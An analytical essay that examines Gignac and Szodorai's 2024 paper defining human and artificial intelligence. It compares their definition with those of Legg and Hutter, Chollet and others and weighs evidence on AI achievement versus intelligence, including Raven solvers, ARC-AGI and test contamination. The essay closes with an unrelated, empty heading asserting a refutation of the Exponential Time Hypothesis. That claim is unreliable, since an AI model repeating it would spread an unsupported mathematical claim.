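# Gignac and Szodorai on Artificial Achievement and Artificial Intelligence

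## The paper's definition of intelligence and the definitions it rejects

*Defining intelligence* is a paper by the psychologists Gilles Gignac, of the University of Western Australia, and Eva Szodorai, of Curtin University. It concerns what "intelligence" should mean when psychologists apply the word to people and computer scientists apply it to machines. It appeared online on 8 April 2024 in *Intelligence*, an academic journal on mental ability.

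Researchers had no agreed definition of intelligence in either psychology or computer science. In 1986, Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked two dozen experts on human intelligence for a definition and got two dozen different answers. Computer scientists also disagree. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher Pei Wang, cites a survey that found hundreds of definitions. Gignac and Szodorai think this holds research back, because people who use one word for different things cannot easily compare results. They propose a single vocabulary for both fields, with separate words for intelligence, achievement and expertise. Using it, they conclude that the AI of the time showed more achievement and expertise than intelligence.

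### Concepts from psychological testing

Psychologists call intelligence a construct because researchers can't observe it directly and must infer it from patterns in what people do. Anxiety and self-esteem are also constructs, as is energy in physics. Gignac and Szodorai treat artificial intelligence as a "computational construct", which researchers infer from a system's output. Since researchers can't compare a test with intelligence itself, they need a clear definition of intelligence to tell whether the test measures it.

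In psychometrics, the branch of psychology that builds and checks such tests, a test must be standardized, reliable and valid. A standardized test has the same instructions and procedure for everyone, so that differences in scores reflect differences between the people. A reliable test gives consistent scores, so someone who scores 100 today should score about 100 next month. A test is valid if testers' interpretation of its scores is justified. A test must be reliable to be valid, but reliability is not enough. For example, a tape measure gives very consistent results, but they are not a measure of intelligence.

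People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, memory for digits, spatial puzzles or arithmetic, tend to do well on the others. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. The average correlation between tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a small number of dimensions that could account for a table of correlations. With mental tests, it regularly yields a general factor, known as *g*, which is positively related to every test and accounts for roughly 35 to 50% of the variation in performance.

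Psychologists disagree about what *g* is. Some have linked it to how fast the brain processes information. Arthur Jensen, one of its best-known defenders, denied that it is a psychological process, since it appears only in comparisons between people. Others explain intelligence without *g*, as a network of narrow abilities that strengthen one another.

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model is the standard classification of cognitive abilities. It places narrow abilities such as induction at the bottom, about 17 broad ones above them, and *g* at the top. One of the broad abilities, fluid reasoning, is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by thinking them through. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a classic test of it, shows a pattern of shapes with a piece missing, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and pick the piece that fits. Another broad ability, comprehension-knowledge, is what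 a person has learned, such as vocabulary. People who are strong in one are usually strong in the other, but a machine can easily be strong in only one, and much of the dispute over AI is about which of them a high score reflects.

### The definition, part by part

The 2024 paper defines human intelligence as a human's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully using ...", almost unchanged from Gignac's 2018 definition. This abstract definition describes what the concept covers, and an operational definition specifies what to measure in a test. Gignac and Szodorai then give corresponding abstract and operational definitions for machines.

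| Definition | Whose maximal capacity | To do what | By what means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, abstract | a human's | achieve a novel goal successfully | perceptual-cognitive processes |
| Human, operational | a person's | complete a novel standardized task with veridical scoring | perceptual-cognitive processes |
| Artificial, abstract | an artificial system's | successfully achieve a novel goal | computational algorithms |
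| Artificial, operational | an artificial system's | complete a novel standardized task with veridical scoring | computational algorithms |

Between people and machines, then, only the owner of the capacity and the means differ. The demand on the two is the same.

The definition includes "maximal capacity" because people do not always use their full ability. Overall intelligence correlates only about 0.45 with how much intellectual effort a person typically makes, so a definition based on everyday behavior would mix ability with motivation.

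The most important word in the definition is "novel." The test-taker should have had no exposure to the task and, ideally, should not know what type of question is coming. This matters because someone who has drilled matrix puzzles for weeks no longer has to work out how to approach them, so a good score reflects preparation at least as much as reasoning.

A "standardized task" gives every test-taker the same chance. "Veridical scoring" means scoring against answers that are objectively correct and widely accepted as correct, so the examiner's taste doesn't affect the result. The paper's example is a multiple-choice question on the meaning of "ambiguous", for which language experts agree on the right option.

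The example of defining "ambiguous" fits poorly with the requirement of novelty, because a person who gets it right has met the word before. Even if the question is new to them, it calls for knowledge they already have. So "novel" cannot mean that everything in the task is unfamiliar. It has to mean something weaker, perhaps that the test-taker has not prepared for this question or this kind of question, but Gignac and Szodorai do not say exactly how unfamiliar a task must be.

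The last part of the definition, on means, is the least restrictive. Perceptual-cognitive processes include attention, seeing, hearing and the combination of the senses. A computational algorithm is any set of rules or procedures that a computer uses to solve a problem, which covers every program. The clause therefore distinguishes human from machine intelligence but doesn't exclude any machine. The word "goal" also means less when applied to machines. Gignac and Szodorai note that programmers set the goal and that a chess program has no wish to win.

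### Lists, circles and adaptation

The closest thing psychology has to an official definition of intelligence is a 1997 statement by Linda Gottfredson, signed by 52 experts, which mentions reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas and learning. Gignac and Szodorai object that this only lists examples, without saying what makes these abilities count as intelligence or what other abilities would.

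The complaint is a little unfair, because the statement begins by calling intelligence "a very general mental capability" and introduces the list with "among other things", as quoted by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) in *Universal Intelligence*. But Legg and Hutter also think a list is the wrong form for a definition. In their view, intelligence is the effect of such capacities, and a machine might achieve the same effect through capacities that humans lack.

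Computer scientists most often define AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that typically require human intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai call this circular, since it leaves human intelligence undefined, and say it describes a goal of the field better than it defines its subject. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, adds that a task may require intelligence of a person but not of a machine. People need planning and several kinds of learning to play chess, whereas Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, won by searching through possible moves.

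The same case is a problem for the definition given by Ben Goertzel, a researcher on artificial general intelligence. His short version is "Achieving complex goals in complex environments". A later version adds the recognition of patterns, which Gignac and Szodorai welcome because it fits what psychologists know about fluid reasoning. They object that Goertzel does not separate new goals from familiar ones. Complex environments often keep producing situations that no one has rehearsed, which is the best reply on Goertzel's behalf, but complexity does not guarantee this. Chess is complex, yet Deep Blue's engineers had prepared it only for chess. Legg and Hutter point out that if someone changed the rules, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. They also describe a very complex environment that gives the full reward whatever one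 does. The objection seems right here, since complexity by itself does not even make a problem hard.

Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Gignac and Szodorai like the second half, because a system with insufficient knowledge has not been trained for the problem at hand. They reject adaptation because the term also covers skin tanning in sunlight and birds migrating with the seasons, which is partly instinctive. It can also be unclear whether an adaptation has succeeded. For example, confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, may be adaptive in general but still lead to bad decisions.

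These examples count against defining intelligence as adaptation alone, but Wang's definition is narrower. The full wording, which Gignac and Szodorai quote, refers to an information-processing system, which rules out skin. Migration is harder to exclude, though one could answer that a bird flying an inherited route already has the knowledge it needs and so doesn't meet the clause about insufficient knowledge. Wang also recognizes that a definition can be too broad. He asks that a working definition be close to common usage, exact, fruitful and simple, and he warns that a concept that covers everything is empty; an ordinary sorting program should not count as intelligent.

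Wang's definition is weaker in some respects than the one the psychologists chose. Legg and Hutter object to its clause about resources. They argue that no one would consider a rat with human-level problem-solving more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests giving success at tasks a somewhat larger role. That would bring Wang's definition closer to Gignac's, which requires the goal to be achieved "successfully".

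### Does a wide range of environments already include new ones?

According to Legg and Hutter, intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that receives information and chooses actions. Gignac and Szodorai find this definition close to their own view but criticize it for not requiring the goals to be new, not specifying maximal capacity, and not addressing the mechanism.

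Two of these are easy to answer. The definition deliberately leaves out mechanism because it has to fit dogs and robots as well as people. Maximal capacity is not an issue because the agent in the formal version is a rule for choosing actions, with no ability that it might leave unused. It therefore has no gap between best and typical performance, though that gap matters a great deal in people.

Novelty takes longer, and the formula is needed for it:

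Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is any environment that a computer could simulate. In each environment, the agent makes observations, acts, and receives rewards, and V is the total reward it can expect, which never exceeds 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the weight given to V. An environment with a ten-bit description has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a twenty-bit description has a weight of about a millionth. The agent's universal intelligence is the sum of the weighted values of V across all environments.

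Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it does superbly in one environment with a small weight and badly in nearly all the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which action tends to bring a reward after each observation scores higher, because it learns at least some regularity in many environments.

Legg and Hutter plainly thought their definition already covered novelty. They write that intelligence is not the ability to deal with a fully known environment, and they rephrase an older definition's mention of situations not met before as "a wide range of environments". The mathematics supports them up to a point. The agent starts each environment with no history and is not told which one it is in. Preparing it for chess, or for a thousand games, adds almost nothing to a score summed over infinitely many environments. To do well, an agent has to handle environments that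 no one specifically prepared it for.

But Legg and Hutter's definition does not strictly require this. Philosophers have long imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every answer in a huge table. Legg and Hutter consider an agent of this kind and say that if it performs well across a wide range of environments, they "simply do not care" how it manages. On Gignac and Szodorai's definition, the same agent would show no intelligence, because someone worked out its answers in advance and it meets nothing new. Legg and Hutter's weighting widens the gap a little. Environments with short programs dominate the sum, so an agent with prepared answers for only the simplest environments would already get a large part of the available score.

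No one could build the full table, so for real machines breadth might still be good evidence of novelty. But no one can run the full test either, because K is not computable, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward. Any actual test uses a finite sample of environments, which a developer can prepare for. Legg and Hutter anticipated this problem. They write that if testers go through the environments in order from the shortest program up, the agent's state must be reset between runs so that it cannot cheat by learning the order. This requirement reintroduces a novelty condition as soon as anyone tries to measure intelligence. The psychologists' objection is therefore weak against the ideal definition but strong against any test derived from it.

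*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes a separate criticism of how universal intelligence weights environments. It supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects basing the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. If that is right, universal intelligence needs another way to decide how much each environment counts.

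### Novelty as a condition or as a degree

Like Gignac and Szodorai, Chollet worries that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He therefore defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" across a range of tasks, relative to its priors (what it knows at the start), its experience (the relevant new information it takes in while learning) and the tasks' "generalization difficulty".

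Generalization difficulty measures, from 0 to 1, how much of a good solution is still missing when one has the shortest program that was perfect in training. Suppose a program has to label points on a line, and in training it sees −0.75 marked "false" and 0.15 marked "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. In the version Chollet uses for his definition, one may also draw on everything in the system at the start.

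For each task, the formula multiplies skill by generalization difficulty and divides by the sum of priors and experience. It then averages the results over tasks, weighting each task by how much it matters. If two systems reach the same skill at a task of difficulty 0.5, both may start with priors that supply 0.2 of the solution, while the first needs 0.2 of experience and the second needs 0.6. Leaving out skill and task weight, the first scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 1.25 and the second scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.6), or about 0.63.

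One of Gignac and Szodorai's two objections to Chollet's definition is that it reduces intelligence to learning, which is only one of many broad abilities in the CHC model. They cite inspection time, the shortest glimpse a person needs to tell which of two lines is longer, which averages about 45 milliseconds in healthy adults. The task requires no learning and almost no knowledge, yet people who need less time tend to do better on more complex abilities, with a correlation of about −0.50.

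That is a fair point about human abilities, but it depends partly on what "learning efficiency" means. In the CHC model, it is the time and effort it takes to store new information in long-term memory, as when one memorises names for faces. Chollet means something much wider, which expressly includes memory and fluid intelligence. In his view, *g* corresponds to the broadest kind of generalization. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, though it finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence.

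Gignac and Szodorai's other objection is that generalization is not always easy to identify, so it is more precise to ask whether a system completes tasks that are new to it. They hold that a task must be new to the system to test its intelligence at all, whereas Chollet treats novelty as a matter of degree. The two views agree when a system starts out with the answers, because the task's generalization difficulty in Chollet's formula then drops to about zero and success counts for almost nothing. His formula gives partial credit for tasks that fall between this case and a wholly unfamiliar task.

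Chollet's version looks better as an account of the concept. Every adult who attempts a matrix puzzle has seen shapes, patterns and tests before. Gignac and Szodorai want to exclude practice with "similar problems", but similarity comes in degrees, and a yes-or-no condition needs a threshold, which they never state. They also say that test-takers should "ideally" not know the type of question, which implies that some tasks are more novel than others. Chollet is also clearer about who a task must be new to. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. The puzzles could be new to the program, but its author had worked out how to solve them and written the method down. Chollet therefore asks that a task be new to the developer as well as to the system.

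The advantage is smaller in actual testing. His quantities rest on the same kind of shortest-program measure as universal intelligence, so no one can calculate them exactly, and he admits that fully quantifying prior knowledge is generally impractical. He recommends comparing systems with similar priors on tasks that neither they nor their developers have seen. Psychologists do something similar when they keep test materials secret. If all test-takers have the same background and no practice, ranking them by performance is close to ranking them by how efficiently they turn what they know into new skill.

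Gignac and Szodorai differ from Chollet on how to interpret the test score of a system that has practised on many similar problems but hasn't seen the test itself. Under Gignac and Szodorai's condition, the score measures achievement. On Chollet's account, it can still be evidence of some intelligence, though it counts for less the more closely the test problems resemble the practised ones.

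## Why the authors say current AI shows achievement, not intelligence

Gignac and Szodorai base their conclusion that the AI of 2024 shows achievement, not intelligence, on their rule that success after practice counts as achievement and on a claim about how developers train and test their systems.

### The argument

Gignac and Szodorai describe intelligence as a broad potential to do well in many domains. Achievement is how far someone has realised that potential in one domain through instruction or practice. PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds' reading, maths and science, measures achievement, as do the American bar and medical licensing exams. People study for such tests, so the material isn't new to them. Expertise is the mastery of a large, organised body of knowledge through long practice, which leads to exceptionally high performance. Likewise, artificial achievement is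 success in a domain that a system's training or programming covered, and artificial expertise is exceptionally high performance gained through extensive training.

The paper does not set out its argument in numbered steps, but it amounts to this:

1. A test score reflects intelligence only if the task is new to the test-taker, who has no prior knowledge of the items, no ready-made strategy and no practice on similar problems.
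2. A high score that comes from instruction or practice reflects achievement or, if it is exceptional, expertise.
3. Developers often train AI systems on the test items or on similar ones, or program in a strategy for solving them.
4. Therefore, the scores of these systems are better evidence of achievement or expertise than of intelligence.

Gignac and Szodorai word their conclusion cautiously. In the abstract, they write that "current evidence more greatly supports the observation of artificial achievement and expertise". In the closing section, they call it "debatable" whether AI's successes signify intelligence, and they apply the new labels to "many" systems, not all.

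Gignac and Szodorai also allow for exceptions, mostly in footnotes. One system learned to classify and produce Japanese speech sounds from single examples. Some language-learning models learn by interacting with the physical world or observing it, instead of training extensively on text. PoseGPT, a system that discusses human body poses, may be capable of limited reasoning about them. Gignac and Szodorai say these cases do not undermine their main aim of a shared vocabulary.

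### What practice does to people's scores

Gignac and Szodorai's first piece of evidence is that intelligence and academic achievement scores share less than 50% of their variance. Shared variance is the square of the correlation, so this means a correlation below about 0.71. One of the two works they cite, *Types of Intelligence and Academic Performance* (Lozano-Blasco, Quílez-Robres and colleagues, 2022), pooled 27 studies with 42,061 participants and found a correlation of 0.367, or about 13% shared variance. But it counted emotional intelligence and people's beliefs about their own intelligence alongside ability tests, so the figure is a poor guide to ability tests alone. *Does Students' Level of Intelligence Moderate the Relationship Between Socio-Economic Status* gives correlations of 0.61 to 0.77 between general intelligence and standardized achievement tests, or 37 to 59% shared variance.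 The top of that range is above Gignac and Szodorai's 50% limit.

The exact share of variance that achievement and intelligence have in common matters less than it seems to, because a figure under 50% wouldn't show that achievement lies outside intelligence. Broad abilities in the CHC model typically correlate at about 0.60 to 0.65, so two of them usually share only around 40% of their variance, and both still count as parts of intelligence. The better reason for separating achievement from intelligence is that people prepare for achievement tests.

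Memory training gives much stronger evidence that preparation changes what a score means. A typical adult can repeat back about seven digits. After about 250 hours of practice, two college students known as S.F. and D.D. reached 82 and 68 digits. D.D. reached 106 after another 350 hours. In *Can short-term memory be trained?*, Norris, Hall and Gathercole (2019) put S.F.'s final span at 79 and explain that he was a long-distance runner who memorised the digits as running times. His span for letters stayed at seven throughout two years of practice.

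Norris and colleagues also ran their own training experiment with 80 adults. According to Gignac and Szodorai, people who trained on digits shown on a screen did not improve at letters or spoken digits.

Memory span is a standard part of intelligence testing. Training raised S.F.'s score from seven digits, which measured his memory, to 79, which mostly measured a technique for memorising digits. Someone who didn't know about the training couldn't tell this from the score.

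Practice on Raven's matrices has a much smaller effect. Bors and Vigneau (2003) gave people the 36-question Advanced Progressive Matrices three times, about 45 days apart, and the average score rose by about two correct answers each time. Gignac and Szodorai report that later studies found this improvement did not come from better reasoning. Lozano and Revuelta (2020) tested whether people were learning the puzzles' rules without realising it. They found no gain in ability, and suggested that those who improved had become familiar with the format or look of the puzzles. Hayes and colleagues (2015) tracked eye movements and traced most of the improvement to better test-taking strategy.

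Two answers out of 36 is a modest distortion, but it is hard to predict the effect of a million practice items from three sittings. S.F. is a better comparison for a machine that trains on one kind of problem.

### Raven solvers and the Tower of Hanoi

Developers train Raven solvers on that scale. *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2022) reviews neural networks built for these puzzles. Raven's original puzzles are too few to train a network, so researchers wrote programs to generate more. The RAVEN collection has 42,000 training puzzles, and the PGM collection has 1.2 million for each of its eight test conditions.

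In PGM's "neutral" condition, the test puzzles have the same mix of objects, attributes and rules as the training puzzles. In the other seven conditions, they follow relations absent from training. A network called MLRN scored 98.0% in the neutral condition but 14.9% in the "extrapolation" condition, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing among the eight answers. The accuracy of another network, MXGNet, fell more gradually, from 89.6% in the neutral condition to 84.6% in the mildest of the others, 69.3% and 64.2% in two more, and between 15.6% and 20.2% in the remaining four.

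These figures are the best support for the 2024 argument, although Gignac and Szodorai do not cite them. The puzzles look alike in every condition, yet a network can be nearly perfect on familiar relations and close to guessing on unfamiliar ones. Małkiński and Mańdziuk draw a similar contrast between people, who often haven't met the task before, and the networks, most of which have had thousands or millions of examples. MXGNet's results also suggest that novelty comes in degrees, as Chollet holds, since its score depended on how the test differed from its training.

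Sometimes a high score doesn't even show achievement at the puzzles. On RAVEN, one network that was given only the answer options, without the puzzle, scored 94.2%, while people who saw everything averaged 84.4%. The network could do this because the correct option tended to be the one whose features were most common among the options. On a corrected version of the test, this kind of network scored 14.2%.

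The paper's other main example, the Tower of Hanoi, fits the argument badly. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Psychologists who use the puzzle as a test don't tell people how to plan their moves. Gignac and Szodorai contrast this with the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS), a program that solves the puzzle. They say OOPS came with preprogrammed algorithms for approaching, organising and solving the problem, and so showed something closer to achievement.

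Schmidhuber, who designed the system, describes it differently in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2004), as a search through possible programs that gives more time to the likelier ones until it finds one that solves the task. The system began with basic instructions and no plan for the Tower of Hanoi, and within a week it could not get beyond three disks. Schmidhuber then had it start with an easier task, writing a number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. In about seven hours, it found a short recursive program (one that calls itself) for this task. After two to three more days, it found a recursive program that solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks. It then solved the puzzle with 30 disks, which takes more than a billion moves. Schmidhuber estimates that experience with the easier task made the search about 1,000 times faster.

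So OOPS found the strategy itself. The best defence of Gignac and Szodorai is that Schmidhuber gave it a lot of other help. He supplied special instructions for moving a disk and for swapping the roles of the pegs, and raised the odds that the system would try them. He also chose a preparatory task that taught it about recursion. Schmidhuber calls this built-in bias "substantial", and on Chollet's definition it would reduce the system's credit. But Gignac and Szodorai claimed that the programming dictated the strategy, and it did not. They can't easily object to the method either. OOPS tested about 94 billion beginnings of programs, which a person would not do to solve the puzzle, but their definition of artificial intelligence includes any computational algorithm.

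### The evidence on language models

The paper has much less evidence on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its two main points about them are contamination and uneven skills.

Contamination, which the paper calls data leakage, happens when test material gets into the training data and inflates the score. Gignac and Szodorai say developers can reduce it but find it hard to avoid entirely, even when they don't deliberately train a model on the test. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't estimate how much of any model's score is due to leakage. Judging by their titles, none of the five works it cites on leakage is about language models; one is about digital pathology and another is about credit scoring.

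Gignac and Szodorai note that some language models could write coherent stories but were surprisingly weak at implicature, which is what a speaker means without saying it. For example, someone who answers a party invitation with "I have to work" is declining. They think this unevenness may be a sign that the models acquired separate skills through specific training.

This argument has some merit, because S.F.'s gap between digits and letters is what training on a single skill produces. But storytelling and implicature are much less alike than digits and letters, which are nearly the same task. A system's performance could also be uneven because it is strong in some abilities and weak in others, which would fit the paper's view that intelligence has many dimensions.

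### Does the conclusion follow?

If someone memorises the answers to an intelligence test, their score no longer measures their intelligence, but they are as intelligent as before. Similarly, a contaminated test fails to measure a system's intelligence, but doesn't show that the system has none. The cautious version of the paper's conclusion is consistent with this, because it is about which interpretation the evidence favours. Elsewhere the paper is less careful and suggests that language models may show achievement "rather than artificial intelligence". This treats the two as alternatives, although the paper defines human achievement as the realisation of intellectual potential, and people who score high on tests of one tend to score high on tests of the other.

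The best reply is that the burden of proof differs for people and machines. If a person has crammed for a test, there is still good reason to think they can reason, because people generally can. There is no such reason for a machine whose developers trained it for the test, so it makes sense not to call it intelligent until it passes a fair one. The case is stronger for the Raven solvers, because many of them did little better than guessing when PGM's harder conditions tested them on unfamiliar relations. That is evidence of a missing ability, and the paper offers nothing comparable for language models.

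A more serious difficulty is that much of what intelligence tests measure is learned. The vocabulary question about "ambiguous" is one example, and four of the 17 broad abilities in the CHC model consist of acquired knowledge: comprehension-knowledge, domain-specific knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. It is hard to see how these four abilities can be part of intelligence if all intelligence requires novelty. But if they are part of it, what a language model has learned should count towards its intelligence too.

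Gignac and Szodorai could answer that general learning is different from training for a test. They hint at this in a footnote, where they say they would rather call the Woodcock-Johnson achievement tests IQ tests because people may not have had specific training on the content. On this view, knowing the word "ambiguous" shows intelligence if someone picked it up over years of reading, but not if they learned it from a list of test words. This works fairly well for people with similar backgrounds, since those who know more words have probably learned more from similar experience.

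It works less well for excluding language models. A model that learned the word from ordinary text without test questions would be in the same position as the reader. One could reasonably object that the model needed far more text than a person does, but this objection relies on learning efficiency, which is central to Chollet's definition and absent from Gignac and Szodorai's.

The third premise also has narrower support than its wording suggests. The Raven solvers learned one kind of puzzle, and OOPS was 20 years old when the paper appeared. The paper's conclusion again cites a Raven solver and OOPS as its examples of trained and programmed success, but neither provides much evidence about a language model that learns from general text and then attempts many kinds of task.

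The paper uses "AI system" for everything from language models to visual recognition, and its claim is about "most current AI systems", many of which were narrow in 2024. This makes the claim easier to accept but less interesting, because few people thought a program that solves Raven's matrices was intelligent in general. For language models, the argument depends on how much each test overlaps with the training data, which testers have to establish with problems the models cannot have seen.

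## Whether AI systems now solve problems that are new to them

Psychologists proposed testing machines on unseen problems long before ChatGPT. In 2011 Watson, a program IBM built for the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, beat two of its champions. Detterman (2011) responded in *A challenge to Watson* by offering to assemble a unique set of tests that would give a computer an actual IQ score. At the first of the challenge's two levels, programmers could give the computer data and then methods for organising it. At the second, they had to supply every algorithm before the data, and the computer had to organise the information by itself, as people do. Detterman wrote that only a computer that passed the second level "could be said to be truly intelligent".

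Detterman doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that someone already had. In 2003, a student project of about 960 lines of code scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. The program could continue series such as 7, 10, 13, 16 by checking for a handful of familiar patterns, and could find missing prefixes and suffixes using a list of 25,143 words. It scored at chance level on all other questions.

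This program could pass tests it had never seen, which Dowe and Hernández-Orallo considered closer to the second level. They did not think it was intelligent. The questions were new to the program, but its programmers knew the formats and had written the rules for solving them. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also warned against making a test from only the IQ questions that machines fail. Such a test would work as a CAPTCHA, the kind of puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and testers would have to keep replacing it as the technology improved.

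Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), suggest that modern language models have met the second level of Detterman's challenge "to some extent", because people in the field know they should not train models on the tests. That is a weak reason, since developers can know this and still let test questions slip into the training data. Ilić and Gignac support it with a 2021 article by Lyu and colleagues, which Gignac and Szodorai had cited a few months earlier for the claim that such leakage is hard to avoid entirely. Ilić and Gignac also acknowledge that models often fail to generalise what they have learned and make mistakes that people easily avoid, and that none of the 12 tests in their study was a fairly pure measure of fluid reasoning.

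Their article responds directly to the 2024 paper, though Gignac is an author of both. Western University's *Is Generative Artificial Intelligence Intelligent?* cites the 2024 paper only in passing, for the point that researchers lack a clear concept of intelligence. The larger debate of 2025 and 2026 is about the same question but did not start from the 2024 paper.

### The argument from behaviour

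In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in a *Nature* commentary that language models already have general intelligence. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, summarizes their argument. They say that we infer other people's understanding from what they say and which problems they solve, without looking inside their heads, and that fairness requires the same standard for machines. They say current models do better by that standard than we demand of individual people.

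The commentary defines general intelligence as "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*). Breadth means ability in many domains, and depth means strong performance within them. The definition does not mention novelty, so Gignac and Szodorai could accept much of the evidence and still say it shows achievement rather than intelligence.

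The difference is clearest in how the commentary treats learning. Critics say that children learn concepts from a few examples while models need vast amounts of data. The commentary replies that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. This is true of chess, but a chess master is a standard example of an expert, and the 2024 paper lists memory for chess positions among the skills that people improve by long practice without getting better at anything else. So the example shows that slow learners can reach the same expertise, which the psychologists never denied.

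In a comment on the Daily Nous post, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour alone. He argues that a big enough look-up table could give all the right outputs without being intelligent, so it matters how a system produces its answers. Legg and Hutter were willing to accept an imaginary machine of this kind as intelligent. When a person without a phone answers well, we know roughly what kind of process produced the answer, and Maudlin thinks that using this knowledge is good reasoning, not bias. An answer that is good evidence of intelligence in a person can therefore be poor evidence of it in a computer.

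This objection is strong for exam questions and weaker for problems that no one has solved, because whoever fills in the table needs the answers first. Salvaggio generally thinks it is circular to judge language models by fluent language, since engineers built them to produce it, but makes a related exception for code. Code either runs or it doesn't, so a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. The same should hold for mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

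*Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* accepts that language models have correctly solved some open problems in mathematics. It argues that success on individual tasks, many of them well known, is not enough evidence of general intelligence, and that people who announce AGI have changed the meaning of the term. That may well be right about the word "general", but it doesn't settle whether the tasks were new to the models, since an open problem can be well known before anyone knows its answer.

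In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) propose judging people and machines by process. They argue that intelligence consists of attempting, failing and revising, and that a finished proof or painting is only a trace of it. They list seven features of the process, including returning to the same material over time, tolerating uncertainty, and deciding which problems are worth solving. They call two systems that give the same outputs "weakly equivalent", and "strongly equivalent" to the extent that the systems also share the seven features.

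One of their examples shows a problem with relying on unseen tasks. Centaur is a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted people's choices better than specialised models did, even on tasks outside its training. But it often still fitted people's choices when testers removed the instructions or made them misleading, which suggests that it was not using their meaning. A model can therefore succeed at an unseen task by exploiting a regularity that the task shares with its training.

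The process criterion is stricter than Gignac and Szodorai's definition, which allows any computational algorithm. Someone who accepts their definition can treat Centaur as a reason to design tests carefully without agreeing that intelligence must involve drafts and failures.

### Puzzles that testers kept private

Chollet designed 1,000 puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, to measure how well a system handles tasks that are new to it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by mirroring it or recolouring some of the cells. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. Chollet published 800 of the puzzles and kept 200 secret. In 2024 the organisers added 100 "semi-private" puzzles for large models that run on their developers' servers, where it is harder to guarantee that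 the puzzles stay secret.

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) gives the scores up to January 2025. The best entry solved 21% of the private puzzles in the 2020 competition, 30% in each of the next two and 53.5% in 2024. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI's o3 solved 87.5% of the semi-private puzzles, which are meant to be about as hard. It ran without the competitions' computing limits, at an estimated cost of $346,000. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough but not proof of AGI, and proposed a new version of the test.

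Pfister and Jud deny that o3's score shows intelligence. They define an agent as more intelligent the more efficiently it achieves diverse goals in diverse worlds with little knowledge, and they say that two features of ARC-AGI let a system score well without this ability. The rules all combine operations from a small, fixed set, and the examples come with answers, so a solver can check any rule before submitting it. A system with enough computing power can therefore try combinations until one fits. Pfister and Jud call this "massive trialling" and say that o3 does it. Most problems in the physical world don't allow this approach. For example, a surgeon can't try many versions of an operation on a patient and keep the best.

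This is a good argument that ARC-AGI covers a narrow kind of problem, but a less convincing one that the puzzles were not new. Each hidden puzzle can have a rule that the solver has never seen, and people also guess at a rule and check it against the examples. The number of combinations also grows quickly. With 50 operations, there are more than 300 million sequences of five, and a solver that can't try them all needs some way to choose which ones to try first.

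Trying many combinations is not a problem under Gignac and Szodorai's definition. The 800 public puzzles are a bigger concern, because anyone can train a system on them and so give it practice on similar problems. Keeping the other 200 secret doesn't prevent this.

The same difficulty affects private IQ tests. *IQ Progression of Large Language Models* (Jaš and Gams, 2025) uses scores from TrackingAI.org, which gives models a public test from Mensa Norway and a private test whose questions are not on the internet. Between May 2024 and September 2025, the best score rose from about 80 to 140 on the public test and from about 70 to 125 on the private one. Jaš and Gams note that older models still do relatively well on the public test, and think contamination may be the reason.

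The 15-point gap is a poor estimate of contamination, because the two tests have different questions and one may simply be harder. The rise of about 55 points on the private test is more interesting, because memorised answers can't explain it if the questions stayed private. But practice on the same kinds of puzzle could explain some of it, since the 960-line program did well on unseen questions in formats its programmers knew.

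### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

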